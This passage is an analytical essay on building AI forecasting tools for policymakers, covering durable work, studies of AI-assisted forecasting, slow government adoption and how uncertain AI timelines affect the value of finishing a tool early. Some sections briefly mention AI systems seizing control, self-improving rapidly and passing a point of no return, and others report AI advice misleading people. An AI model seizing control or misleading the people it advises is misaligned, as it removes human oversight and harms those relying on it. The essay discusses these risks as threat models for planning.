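If nobody can predict when someone else would have built a tool, a builder can choose work that will still be useful when the next model arrives. Finnveden proposed tests for this in his 2024 essay for Forethought. The first, based on the bitter lesson, is whether the work benefits from more computing power, as his suggested question-writing system would, rather than substituting human know-how for it. A list of forecasting tips written by experts becomes less useful with each new model, because newer models depend on it less.

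The second test is whether industry will do the same thing better. Companies have strong reasons to build AI agents that can work for longer, use ordinary software and learn from artificial data. Finnveden would leave this work to them, even though a good forecaster needs it. He suggests that forecasting projects stay in close touch with the people building general models, and he sees a case for starting some projects inside AI companies. An outside team may become uncompetitive if the companies keep their best models to themselves.

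He also prefers ambitious tools that can take on large amounts of analysis and become more valuable as models improve, such as an assistant that works through possible threats with a government. An AI system that only finds and combines medical trials could do that job perfectly without helping much with strategic decisions.

Good data and good evaluations tend to pass these tests, and a benchmark can motivate developers for years. Metaculus's GPT-4o bot was obsolete after three seasons, but the tournament that showed this was still running two years after it began, and it had shown developers which approaches worked. Benchmarks become obsolete too. A system scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 less than a year after the benchmark launched. A forecasting test should last longer, since there are always new events to ask about and the questions can get harder.

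Some of the data that stays useful longest comes from the past. To learn which methods work for predictions a year or more ahead, researchers would like to test a model that knows nothing about recent years. Halawi and colleagues kept later news out of their tests by allowing only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. Finnveden thinks better ways of dating old text are worth working on now.

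He also suggests training models on text in the order in which people wrote it. Saving a copy at intervals would give researchers a series of models, each trained only on text written up to a certain date. No small team can afford to do this at full scale, and a company would not risk an expensive training run on an untested method. But a small team could test whether the method makes small models worse. The company has to choose the order of the data before training begins, so the result is useful only if it arrives before then.

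On these tests, the scaffolding that wins forecasting tournaments is mostly temporary, though parts of it may last. The AIA developers consider information search their system's most important component, and Metaculus advises bot makers to work on research more than on reasoning. Mantic's AI has access to paywalled specialist datasets that general models can't easily reach. Better reasoning alone won't give a model access to them, although a large company could buy the same access at any time.

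## Would the right people use the tool in time, and would it help them?

A forecasting tool that beats every general model does no good if the people making important decisions never use it, or if it makes their decisions worse. Experiments with volunteers give some evidence on whether AI advice helps. The best evidence on whether officials would use it comes from a forecasting system that American intelligence agencies built and ran for ten years but rarely cited.

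### Does AI advice improve people's forecasts?

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that people forecast more accurately with help from a leading AI model. The study recruited people online, and 991 of them answered six questions about future events with an AI assistant. Each person received $5, with the chance of another $100 for accurate forecasts. One group had a leading model of the time, prompted to reason as the best forecasters do, by breaking a problem into parts and looking for its own mistakes. A second group had a leading model prompted to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often similar things have happened before). The control group had a weaker model that would not give forecasts. Both groups with a leading model were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group.

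The deliberately bad adviser therefore helped about as much as the good one. One question produced extreme results, and without it the good adviser improved accuracy by 41% and the bad one by 29%. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the trial doesn't show why a bad adviser helps at all. Perhaps almost any definite number gives an untrained person a better starting point than a hunch. If so, a mediocre tool already delivers much of the benefit, and getting a better one some months early adds less. The value of a speed-up depends on how much better the new tool is than what people would otherwise have used, often a general chatbot.

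More recent evidence is less encouraging. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) put 78 adults in Berkeley, California, into teams of three and asked them to forecast events then open for betting on Polymarket. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 had one of four models, ranging from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Each person entered their own forecast. Ming left out one person with an impossible score and grouped those with AI by how they had used it. The error in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time scores 25.

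| Who made the forecasts | People | Error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| The four models alone, on average | none | 5.5 |
| The market price | none | 3.5 |

People who reasoned with the model did better than the average model alone, though not quite as well as the market. Those who used it to confirm a guess did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question. The 42 people with AI had an average error of about 13.5, only slightly lower than that of the people without it and more than twice that of the models alone. Even the people who adopted the model's answer did much worse than the models, perhaps because they worded their questions less clearly than the researcher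 had.

This is a pilot, as Ming says, and the groups are small. Ming sorted people by style after watching them work, so the results can't show whether someone who confirmed a guess would have done better by reasoning with the model. Teammates also worked together, so their forecasts were probably alike, but the analysis counts each person separately, which may make the results look more certain than they should.

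It is also unclear how a tool could steer people towards the better style. Among people without AI, those with higher scores on reasoning tests forecast better, but among people with AI the scores made no difference. Their accuracy was instead modestly correlated with a habit of seeing things from other people's point of view. Ming also gave 30 other people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. A larger share of them reasoned well with it, 30% compared with 21%, but those who would otherwise have copied an answer did no better than people without AI, and nearly everyone disliked the model.

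In other experiments, AI advice made people's answers worse. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants who could consult an AI whose advice was usually wrong almost stopped admitting ignorance. They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, so the advice must have led some of them away from correct answers. Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and overrule it more, which partly corrected the problem. The consultancy BCG found a similar effect in 2023, when participants given GPT-4 did 40% better at inventing products but 23% worse on a business problem beyond the model's abilities. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4 and will mislead people less often, but people who come to expect good answers may be less likely to notice a bad one.

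### From volunteers to officials

None of these people was deciding anything for a government or an AI company. They answered questions that someone else had written, and events soon showed who was right. A minister first has to work out which question matters. The relevant papers may be secret, and the minister usually wants to know how different policies would change the outcome, the kind of forecast AI systems have been worst at. Even with an accurate answer, the minister then has to persuade colleagues who have their own reasons to doubt it.

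Officials might benefit less or more from the tool than the volunteers did. A minister who consults a forecaster after announcing a policy is much like Ming's nine people who checked a guess, and ministers aren't paid for accuracy. But officials have staff who can question a forecast for days, and the tools are improving. Two of Ming's four models were small ones that a serious forecasting company would not rely on now.

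A funder should therefore allow for some chance that a tool does harm. In the earlier calculation, a forecaster cut the chance of a grave error by 2 percentage points. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance of that reduction and a 30% chance that the ministry uses the tool to confirm what it has already decided, which raises the risk by 1 point. With these invented numbers, the expected benefit falls from 2 points to 1.1. A team might increase the benefit more by teaching officials to challenge the tool's forecasts than by making them slightly more accurate.

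### Accurate forecasts that hardly anyone cited

In 2010, the American intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff used points to bet on whether particular events would happen. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) report in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that these forecasts were more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports. Yet one person they interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished reports ever cited the market, and its funding expired in 2020.

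No agency wanted to run the prediction market permanently. The National Intelligence Council took it on, then handed it back to IARPA, the research agency that had helped to launch it. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system wasn't their job. IARPA had also paid for a contest between forecasting methods. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, identified the most accurate forecasters and gave their predictions more weight, and its forecasts beat the market's. None of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to put such forecasts into a finished report. Building either system three months sooner would have left the policymakers who read those reports no better informed.

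Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew these programmes and sorted their answers by the obstacle each implied:

- 60% pointed to bureaucratic politics. Analysts who have made a career as experts may resent a system that gives a junior colleague's forecast as much weight as theirs, and may fear that managers will judge them by their numbers.
- 56% pointed to decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities.
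- 48% pointed to ignorance of how accurate the platforms were.

Only 8% mentioned difficulty of use or lack of transparency, so a better interface would have done little here, though it can get people to use some neglected tools.

The interviews are limited evidence because the interviewers drew mostly on their own contacts and inferred what had gone wrong from answers about how to make future programmes last. The accuracy claim is also disputed. Intelligence reports often contain no explicit probabilities, so the study behind the claim had five outside analysts read the reports and judge what probabilities they implied. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, argued that the comparison did not settle the matter. If he is right, the agencies had somewhat better reasons for ignoring the market.

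Forecasting has not failed everywhere. Perry World House (2022), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, contrasted the American failures with success in the United Kingdom, and reported that the US National Intelligence Council was about to try again. Companies have a poorer record. *Why I generally don't recommend internal prediction markets or forecasting tournaments*, an essay by a veteran of the Good Judgment Project, reports that few firms set up forecasting systems and that most that did have abandoned them.

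This history suggests that officials may ignore AI forecasters too. Finnveden raises this worry but thinks organisations will adopt AI more readily. He guesses that human forecasting methods are useful, but not enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, so professionals can ignore them and are slow to change their habits. People already judge AI systems by numerical scores, so an AI forecaster can give probabilities and be scored on them without a profession having to change its culture first. He expects that AI will eventually outperform human experts by so much that organisations will have a strong incentive to switch.

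Finnveden's reply deals best with the ignorance that 48% of the interviewees mentioned, because a large and growing advantage is hard to miss. It is weaker against bureaucratic politics and lack of interest, since a more accurate machine threatens an expert's standing more than a colleague's forecasts do. The incentive to switch is also strongest where rivals can replace an organisation. A trading firm that ignores good forecasts loses money to firms that use them, but a foreign ministry has no competitor that could replace it. Adoption may also come too late. If ministries adopt AI forecasters two years after the critical period, Finnveden will have been right that they would eventually do so, but the tools won't have informed the decisions they were meant for.

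### How slowly governments take up AI

Officials are trying more AI than before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI in American federal agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023. But nearly 60% of the uses with a reported stage were still pilots or had not started. The counts are rough, because agencies report on themselves and some listed ordinary statistical software. They also leave out the Defense Department and some of the intelligence agencies, where many of the most dangerous decisions would arise.

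Several of the delays come from rules written for software that changes slowly:

- An agency starts planning its budget about a year and a half before the financial year begins, so it has to guess what AI will be able to do by then.
- Security officials approve a system as it stands on one date, and a major change usually means another assessment.
- Asking the public for feedback on a system can require an approval that takes six to nine months.

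Brookings warns that a pilot may be obsolete before the agency can expand it.

Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, expects the American government to fall further behind private companies. Companies that profit from AI gain money and experience that help them use the next system, while agencies still lack technical staff, rely on old computers and are reluctant to try new things because success brings little reward. Even a constant delay does more damage as AI improves faster. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, an agency a year behind has tools that can handle tasks only an eighth as long as the best tools can.

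The adoption lag is probably shorter inside AI companies, whose staff use new models first. Finnveden considers these staff among the most important users. But they also have the best general models, so a specialised tool adds less to what they can already do.

### When the lag swallows a head start

Finishing a tool early can still help when adoption is slow. Suppose a ministry takes nine months to approve any forecaster, counted from the day the supplier submits it. A team that finishes three months early still gets its tool into use three months early, because approval takes nine months either way. The gain is lost only if even the earlier date of use falls after the critical event.

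The head start does disappear when the obstacle ends on a fixed date and both tools would be finished before then. If the ministry cannot put confidential papers into an outside system until a secure network opens in month 30, tools finished in months 21 and 24 both come into use in month 30. The same happens when the obstacle is an unwilling official who retires that month.

With annual budgets, a short head start can gain a full year or nothing. The American financial year begins on 1 October, and according to Brookings, planning for the year that starts in October 2028 begins around April 2027. If we treat that as a strict deadline, a tool that proves itself in March 2027 can have money in October 2028, while one that proves itself in June 2027 waits until October 2029, so a three-month head start gains a year. If the two dates were June and September 2027, it would gain nothing. A team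 that doesn't know where the deadline falls has a one-in-four chance of gaining twelve months and a three-in-four chance of gaining none, so the average gain is still three months. A team that knows the deadline can plan for it, and finishing a week before it instead of a week after brings the money forward by a year.

Agencies can sometimes get money sooner. The Technology Modernization Fund, for example, pays for projects outside the ordinary budget, though it requires detailed plans and usually repayment.

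Shortening the lag may also be a cheaper way to gain months than speeding up development. Building a fashionable tool may bring it forward by weeks, while government waits often last most of a year, and companies compete far less to shorten them. A ministry that learns to approve AI systems in six months instead of twelve gets every later tool six months sooner, whoever makes it, and keeps that gain when new models come out. The malaria grant in Ghana, Kenya and Malawi gained about a year by shortening the lag for a vaccine that already existed.

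Nobody has compared the cost of a month gained in development with the cost of a month gained in adoption, so this argument rests on a few cases. Work on adoption may also only speed up something that would have happened anyway. The American government, for example, is already rewriting its approval process for cloud software to make it faster (FedRAMP 20x). A charity that pushes for the same reform can take credit only for the months by which it brings the change forward.

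Vaintrob suggests several ways to shorten the lag, including standard contracts for AI, higher pay for technical staff, and letting one agency accept a security approval that another has already given. Most of these need officials to act, and a small team outside government can do little more than persuade them, but it can prepare for a sudden change. Vaintrob expects that a crisis may make agencies adopt AI in a hurry after years of delay, and proposes teams of experts ready to join the government at short notice. If a crisis does cut the lag from a year to a few weeks, officials will probably choose among tools that already work and that someone has checked. A forecaster that had seemed too early to find a customer could then be used during the crisis.

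### What becomes scarce when AI does the building

The case for working on adoption grows stronger as AI takes over more of the development. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) describes a change in the main obstacle to better tools for finding out what is true. Two years earlier, the underlying models were too weak. By 2026 they were good enough for many useful tools, but nobody had yet made the effort to build them. As AI systems do more of the designing, programming and testing, rich organisations will be able to buy that effort, and Forethought expects three other things to hold tools back.

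Computing power matters because whoever pays for the most automated research can build the best tools. Adoption matters too. People adopt tools they trust and come to trust the tools that others use, so early versions shape what everyone relies on later, which may be a bad tool. Developers also need a way to check what is true. They can improve a coding assistant quickly because a program either works or doesn't. It is much harder to tell whether a philosophical argument has made a question clearer or only more satisfying to think about. Developers can ask human judges, but people become the slow and expensive part once machines do everything else.

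Cheap automation shrinks the lead that a small team can gain by writing software. Work that has to happen at human speed keeps its value, such as earning a ministry's trust or collecting five years of meeting notes that record how experts reach their decisions.

Forecasting, Forethought's first worked example, does well on most counts. Automated researchers can test a new method by comparing its forecasts with what happens, except when the forecasts are too far ahead to wait for. Investors probably already want to fund the work. Forethought also expects adoption to be fairly easy, because a powerful forecaster will build up an impressive public record. The remaining constraint is data, and Forethought thinks the most useful investment for now may be models trained only on older text, which Finnveden also wants for testing forecasting methods.

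The main obstacle is different for each of the other two example tools. For a system that rates the truth of news stories, Forethought worries most about trust, because people could come to depend on an untrustworthy one. For a system that does philosophy, it worries most about how to check the system's answers.

The weakest step in the forecasting example is the expectation that people will adopt the tool. The American prediction market had a ten-year record, but the agencies that owned it hardly used it. An AI forecaster's record will be public and probably more striking, which should persuade traders quickly and help persuade officials who don't know how good such systems are. But it won't give analysts who fear being scored on numerical forecasts, or ministers who don't think in probabilities, a reason to change.

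Where adoption is the main obstacle, Forethought recommends getting early versions into use even if they aren't very good, so that people get used to them and the builders learn what goes wrong. Finnveden also wants AI forecasting services to start working with important users as soon as the tools begin to function, or even before. For governments, though, he leaned in 2024 towards improving the tools elsewhere first, because he expected more friction with them. He held this view weakly and said he would be glad to see someone who knew governments well try sooner.

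Long government approval times are a reason to start sooner. If approval takes a year, a team that waits for an excellent forecaster before approaching a ministry can't deploy it until a year after it is ready. The team could instead submit a modest forecaster now and replace the model as better ones appear. Under the American security rules, a major change like this would normally require a fresh assessment, so the plan saves time only if the ministry agrees in advance not to treat a new model as a new system.

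## What is left of the gain if the critical period is misjudged?

A team can finish its forecaster early, get a ministry to approve it and teach officials to question it, and still be wrong about the year in which it will matter. If the decisive event is equally likely to happen at any time in the next thirty years, the chance that it falls within the three months gained is one in 120. In the worked example, the chance of preventing a grave error is then one in 15,000, after allowing for the 60% chance that the effort gains no time.

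The team can't save its lead for later. If the critical period comes two years after rivals catch up, everyone will have an equally good tool by then. The people who estimate the date also often want to build the tool, so they have a motive to expect the critical period just when the tool will be ready. The objection is that a few months matter only if the lead happens to overlap with the critical period, which nobody can predict.

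### What opens and closes the window

Most forecasts give the date when AI systems will gain some ability, but the critical period is a stretch of time in which people can still change the outcome. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a post on his AI newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) separates several dates that people tend to confuse, including when AI takes over AI research, when AI is visibly in charge, and the point of no return. The critical period ends at the point of no return, because human decisions can no longer change the outcome after that. He expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so it may be hard to tell when the period has ended.

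People disagree more about when the window opens. One possibility is that it opens when AI systems can do much of the work of handling the danger, while people can still control them. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough Forethought research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor, considers the length of that period in comparing full automation of AI research at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They expect the 2027 date to leave little time to use controlled AI workers before superintelligence arrives, and later dates to bring slower progress afterwards and so a longer period. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production, and these work at different speeds. MacAskill and Taylor think AI will probably automate the fastest one first, so early automation suggests rapid progress afterwards.

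A team that is wrong about the date of the critical period is probably wrong about its length as well. Three months cover a quarter of a one-year period but only a twentieth of a five-year one.

Events before the danger arrives also affect the window. In Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Oliver Sourbut describe three possible paths. The last column of the table shows what each path would mean for a decision tool.

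| Path | What happens | What it means for the window |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | AI changes little until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly | short, with little warning, and today's institutions make the decisions |
| Turbocharged economy | AI drives growth in many industries while research still needs people | long, with many decisions, perhaps under different leaders |
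| Epistemics first | AI becomes part of how people find information, decide and cooperate | opens when people begin to rely on decision tools |

On the silent path, if a forecasting tool reached AI companies three months early, those months might cover much of the critical period. The critical period is longer on the economic path, but a tool designed for a ministry as it works today may not suit anyone by the time the hardest decisions come.

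On the third path, decision tools are the first transformation. The AI would work in the background of search engines, social platforms and government offices, and people would come to depend on it much as they depend on electricity. A team that brought a trustworthy tool into use some months early would already be competing with less trustworthy tools while people were still deciding what to rely on. If the better tools won, people would also face later dangers understanding their situation better and with better ways of cooperating.

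Vaintrob and her colleagues think people may be able to change the order of these events. If the silent path is likely but not certain, speeding up other uses of AI might make it less likely. A builder would then have some influence over when the window opens, though one small team would have only a little.

They give two reasons to doubt that the silent path is the only one worth planning for. Technology rarely advances in large jumps, and today's AI systems already seem close to being able to change a good deal. But they are more confident that the order matters than they are about which order to expect. They already favoured decision tools, so their article is weak evidence that those tools will come first.

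### How far the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has moved its dates by years in both directions. Its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI agents taking over programming and AI research by 2027, though the group presented this as only one possibility. By January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the group thought fully autonomous programming would probably come in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026).

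Then the dates moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group defines an automated coder as an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates were only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident in them.

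Three months later they changed their minds much more sharply, mainly because of a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR studied Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for 11 weeks and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

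In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as it apparently did. So they had become more confident in their forecasts shortly before a result that was very unlikely under their model.

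According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the true speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one. The index behind METR's estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

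Lifland and colleagues used several methods besides their main model, and most point to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence because some of the methods rest on Anthropic's own figures. One extrapolates from staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up, and METR gave little weight to such estimates. In an informal poll, staff said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

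In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam rejects the whole approach, arguing that forecasters have relied on tests that a machine can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's tests would suggest. But he had little comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so his finding and METR's could both be right.

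Mowshowitz agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects it by 2030, and that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months.

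For someone choosing what to build, the size of these revisions matters more than the most recent forecast. In January, a tool due in late 2027 would have looked several years early for a danger that the forecasters expected in the 2030s. By November, the same tool looked barely in time.

### What a slowdown would do

All these dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on all the leading companies to slow down. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Amodei made the call during METR's study, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes, so progress at his own company was speeding up at the time. In late November, companies were still discussing how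 to measure the pace. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had suggested using the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A slowdown is therefore possible but still some way off.

A slowdown could lengthen the critical period or only postpone it. If companies stop while AI is useful but still weak enough to control, people get more time to use the tools they have. Suppose this extends the window in the worked example, so that the critical event is equally likely to fall at any time from month 12 to month 60, rather than from month 12 to month 36. The three months gained then cover 3/48 of the window, or 6.25%, half as much as before. The team's lead is worth less because the default tool is now more likely to be ready in time, which is good for the world.

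If companies stop developing more capable models before any model can support the tool, both the tool and the danger are delayed, and a team that had planned to finish early can't finish.

A slowdown may also create new decisions. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If governments negotiate that agreement from month 21 to month 27, a negotiation aid that arrives in month 21 helps for all six months, three more than one that arrives in month 24. Having the tool early would then be worth more during the pause than in an ordinary period, provided the negotiators were willing to use it.

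### Too early, too late or the wrong tool

A team can be too early if the models aren't yet good enough for the tool to work, however well the team designs it. A team that had sold GPT-4's forecasts to a ministry in 2023, when they were not significantly better than answering 50% to every question, would have gained nothing by being early, and might have made officials wary of later tools that worked. Models may not have been good enough at conditional forecasting in 2026 either.

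The tool may also work well but become obsolete before anyone needs it. Alexander estimated that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, a ministry facing its hardest decision a year from now could get forecasts from an ordinary chatbot that are as good as today's specialised ones. The early tool's track record, working relationships and approved procedures might still be valuable, but its accuracy, which the team worked hardest on, would no longer be an advantage.

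Being too late is worse for the team than being too early. A team that is early still has its staff and data, and can try again if it has money left. If a government deploys a dangerous system in month 18, a forecasting tool that arrives in month 21 can't help with that decision. It will be useful only if a later danger arises that it suits.

The third mistake is to predict the date correctly but prepare for the wrong danger. A team might build an AI tool to verify arms treaties, then find that the critical decision is whether an AI company should let its systems run their own research. In a forum post about the article on the three paths, Lizka Vaintrob warned against assuming that advanced AI will arrive in a world otherwise like today's. If that assumption is wrong, she thinks, most preparation based on it could be nearly worthless. The team may have built its tool for officials who no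 longer have the power to decide, or for an approval process abandoned in a crisis.

General tools reduce this last risk, but they do less about any one danger. Suppose there are four equally likely dangers. A specialised tool cuts the chance of a grave error by 5 percentage points if one particular danger comes, and a general forecasting tool cuts it by 2 points whichever danger comes. On average, the specialised tool cuts the chance by 1.25 points and the general one by 2. The specialised tool is the better choice only if the team is more than 40% sure that its chosen danger will come. These numbers are invented, but any team faces the question of how sure it is about which danger will come, which is separate from the question of when.

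### The worked example with other windows

The ordering formula shows how much of the gain remains if the dates are wrong. As before, the team brings a tool due in month 24 forward by three months, and having it in time cuts the chance of a grave error by 2 percentage points. The table does not account for the chance that the effort fails.

| When the event could fall, with every month equally likely | Chance that it falls in the three months gained | Cut in the chance of a grave error |
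|---|---|---|
| Months 12 to 36 | 12.5% | 0.25 points |
| Months 30 to 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Months 0 to 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Months 0 to 120 | 2.5% | 0.05 points |
| Even odds of months 12 to 36 or months 30 to 60 | 6.25% | 0.125 points |

The ordering value is zero only if the event can't fall between months 21 and 24. If the event must fall between months 30 and 60, the team is too early, and if it must fall between months 0 and 18, the team is too late.

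Someone who says that nobody knows when the critical period will come can't also be sure that it will miss those three months, which weakens the simplest form of the objection. If the event is equally likely to fall at any time in ten years, the team keeps a fifth of the gain it would have had with the two-year window. If there is an even chance that the two-year window is wrong and the event will come later, the team keeps half.

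A team can also underestimate the tool's value by misjudging the critical period. A cautious team might treat the event as equally likely at any time over ten years and estimate a 2.5% chance. If the event could happen only between months 18 and 30, the true chance was 25%.

But a weaker form of the objection still holds, because a gain above zero may be too small to be worth the money. The thirty-year span at the start of this section left one chance in 15,000, after allowing for failure. This matters little to a funder choosing between two tools with similar default dates, because the uncertainty about the event affects both about equally. Work that would be equally useful in any year, such as training officials to weigh forecasts, loses much less value if the date is wrong, so a very wide window is a reason to prefer it.

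The recent forecasts give some idea of how quickly the answer can change. Suppose a team treats the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher as the critical event, and its own tool is due in late 2027. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the event comes that year, with every month equally likely, then bringing the tool forward by three months within the year has a 10% chance of covering the event. If the team had given 2027 only a 10% chance in January 2026, when forecasts put the event later, the chance of covering it would have been 2.5%. The 40% and 10% estimates for 2027 are assumptions, but a fourfold change in under a year is plausible given how far the forecasters moved. A tool due in 2030 would probably have lost value over the same months, because more of the risk would now come before the tool could arrive.

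A team that is two years too early also loses most of the use value, but an error of a few months matters less when the critical period is long. If the period runs from month 22 to month 60, a team that expected it to start in month 20 still has two of its three extra months inside it.

### The gap between the tool and the danger

The same progress in AI often brings both the tool and the danger, but the table keeps the tool's date fixed and changes only the danger's. When better models arrive sooner than expected, people can build a better forecaster sooner, and AI companies also face dangerous decisions sooner.

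If everything in the first row of the table happens twice as fast, the default tool comes in month 12, the team gains a month and a half, and the event falls somewhere between months 6 and 18. The chance that the early tool makes the difference is 1.5/12, still 12.5%. The formula depends only on the event's timing relative to the tool, compared with the length of the speed-up, so a mistake about the pace of AI doesn't change the answer if it stretches or shrinks all of these times by the same proportion.

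The team may therefore not need to know the year. Suppose that a new generation of models makes both a tool and a danger possible. By default, someone else would turn the models into a working tool in six months, and the team can do it in three. The danger is equally likely to come at any time in the first year after the models appear. The team's effort matters if the danger comes between three and six months after the models appear, which has a 25% chance (3/12). The chance is the same whether the models appear in 2027 or 2035. AISI's measurement of how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones is similar, since it counts the months defenders have after each closed model appears and doesn't depend on the year.

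A commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, an essay about AI safety research, makes the same point in reverse. Even if AI speeds up all research, what matters is how fast safety work goes relative to capabilities work. Finishing safety work sooner doesn't help if catastrophic AI is brought forward by even more. Likewise, faster research helps a tool builder only if the tool speeds up at least as much as the danger.

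The clearest way this can go wrong is that some steps don't speed up with AI. Suppose the team originally expects to finish building in month 12 and its rivals in month 15, and a ministry then takes nine months to approve either tool. If AI progress doubles in speed but approval still takes nine months, the early tool comes into use in month 15 and the default tool in month 16.5. The event falls between months 6 and 18, so the chance that it falls between the two arrivals is still 12.5%. But if progress is four times as fast, the event comes between months 3 and 9 and the early tool doesn't arrive until month 12, so bringing it forward by a few weeks makes no difference.

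The danger may also have nothing to do with AI progress, as when a treaty expires on a fixed date or a natural virus starts to spread. In those cases, the date the tool arrives does matter, though a treaty's expiry date is at least public, so the team can plan for it.

Even when AI progress drives both the danger and the beneficial tool, it may bring the danger sooner. METR's index covers easily checked tasks, such as much of programming, which are the tasks developers can improve AI at fastest. Checking whether an AI has given a minister good advice is much harder. If AI companies automate their own research first, as on the silent path, the danger could come long before anyone has a trustworthy AI adviser.

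An outside team can build only on models it can use, and according to The Indian Express, the systems behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased models. If companies keep their best models to themselves for longer, the tool will fall further behind the danger, which depends on the internal models. A team inside the company, or one with early access, would not have this problem.

The danger may also come later relative to the tool. If Naam is right that AI is much weaker at long, messy research tasks than the tests suggest, a superhuman AI researcher may be years away. A forecaster that reads some articles and answers in five minutes doesn't need to do such tasks, so the default tool would be ready well before the danger. The team's speed-up would then add almost nothing, because everyone would already have time to prepare.

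Finally, automation may shrink the team's lead faster than it shrinks everything else, so that doubling the pace of AI cuts the lead to a tenth. In the last example, the team needed three months and its rivals needed six. If the rivals also need only three, the team gains nothing in any year.

### Whether to bet on an early date

A team choosing a date might think it safest to wait until the danger is easier to see, and Ord made a case for this in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He argued that people see distant threats poorly, so early work is often on the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or something that others would have done anyway. Later work can also use tools that don't exist yet. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

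He also listed reasons to act early. Correcting a mistaken plan sooner means people follow it for less time. Skills and good organisation are useful for longer if people acquire them early. Money, or an hour spent persuading others to join, can grow into many more hours of work. Some work must be done in sequence, like building the floors of a skyscraper, so adding more people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this last reason, and examples from business suggested to him that it called for a head start of a couple of years at most.

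Ord advised spending the next decade mostly on building up general resources and working out what to do, and leaving much of the detailed research for later. He based this partly on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most cited group. Anyone who took these dates literally and saved all the detailed work for the 2030s would be badly placed if the forecasts of November 2026 are right. Ord did allow for some early research, because it helps people find out whether a risk is real and attract others to the subject.

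His argument for waiting is weaker when the danger is near, because a team building a tool for next year can predict fairly well who will use it and which models it will run on. The argument still applies to a specialised tool for 2035, and more strongly if AI systems will be able to build that tool in a weekend by then.

MacAskill and Taylor argue that a person should consider how likely each date is and how much good the person's work would do if that date were right. Like Cotton-Barratt, they think work on an early danger is more neglected. They also expect AI systems to be more likely to seize control if progress is fast. But a later date gives people longer to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem.

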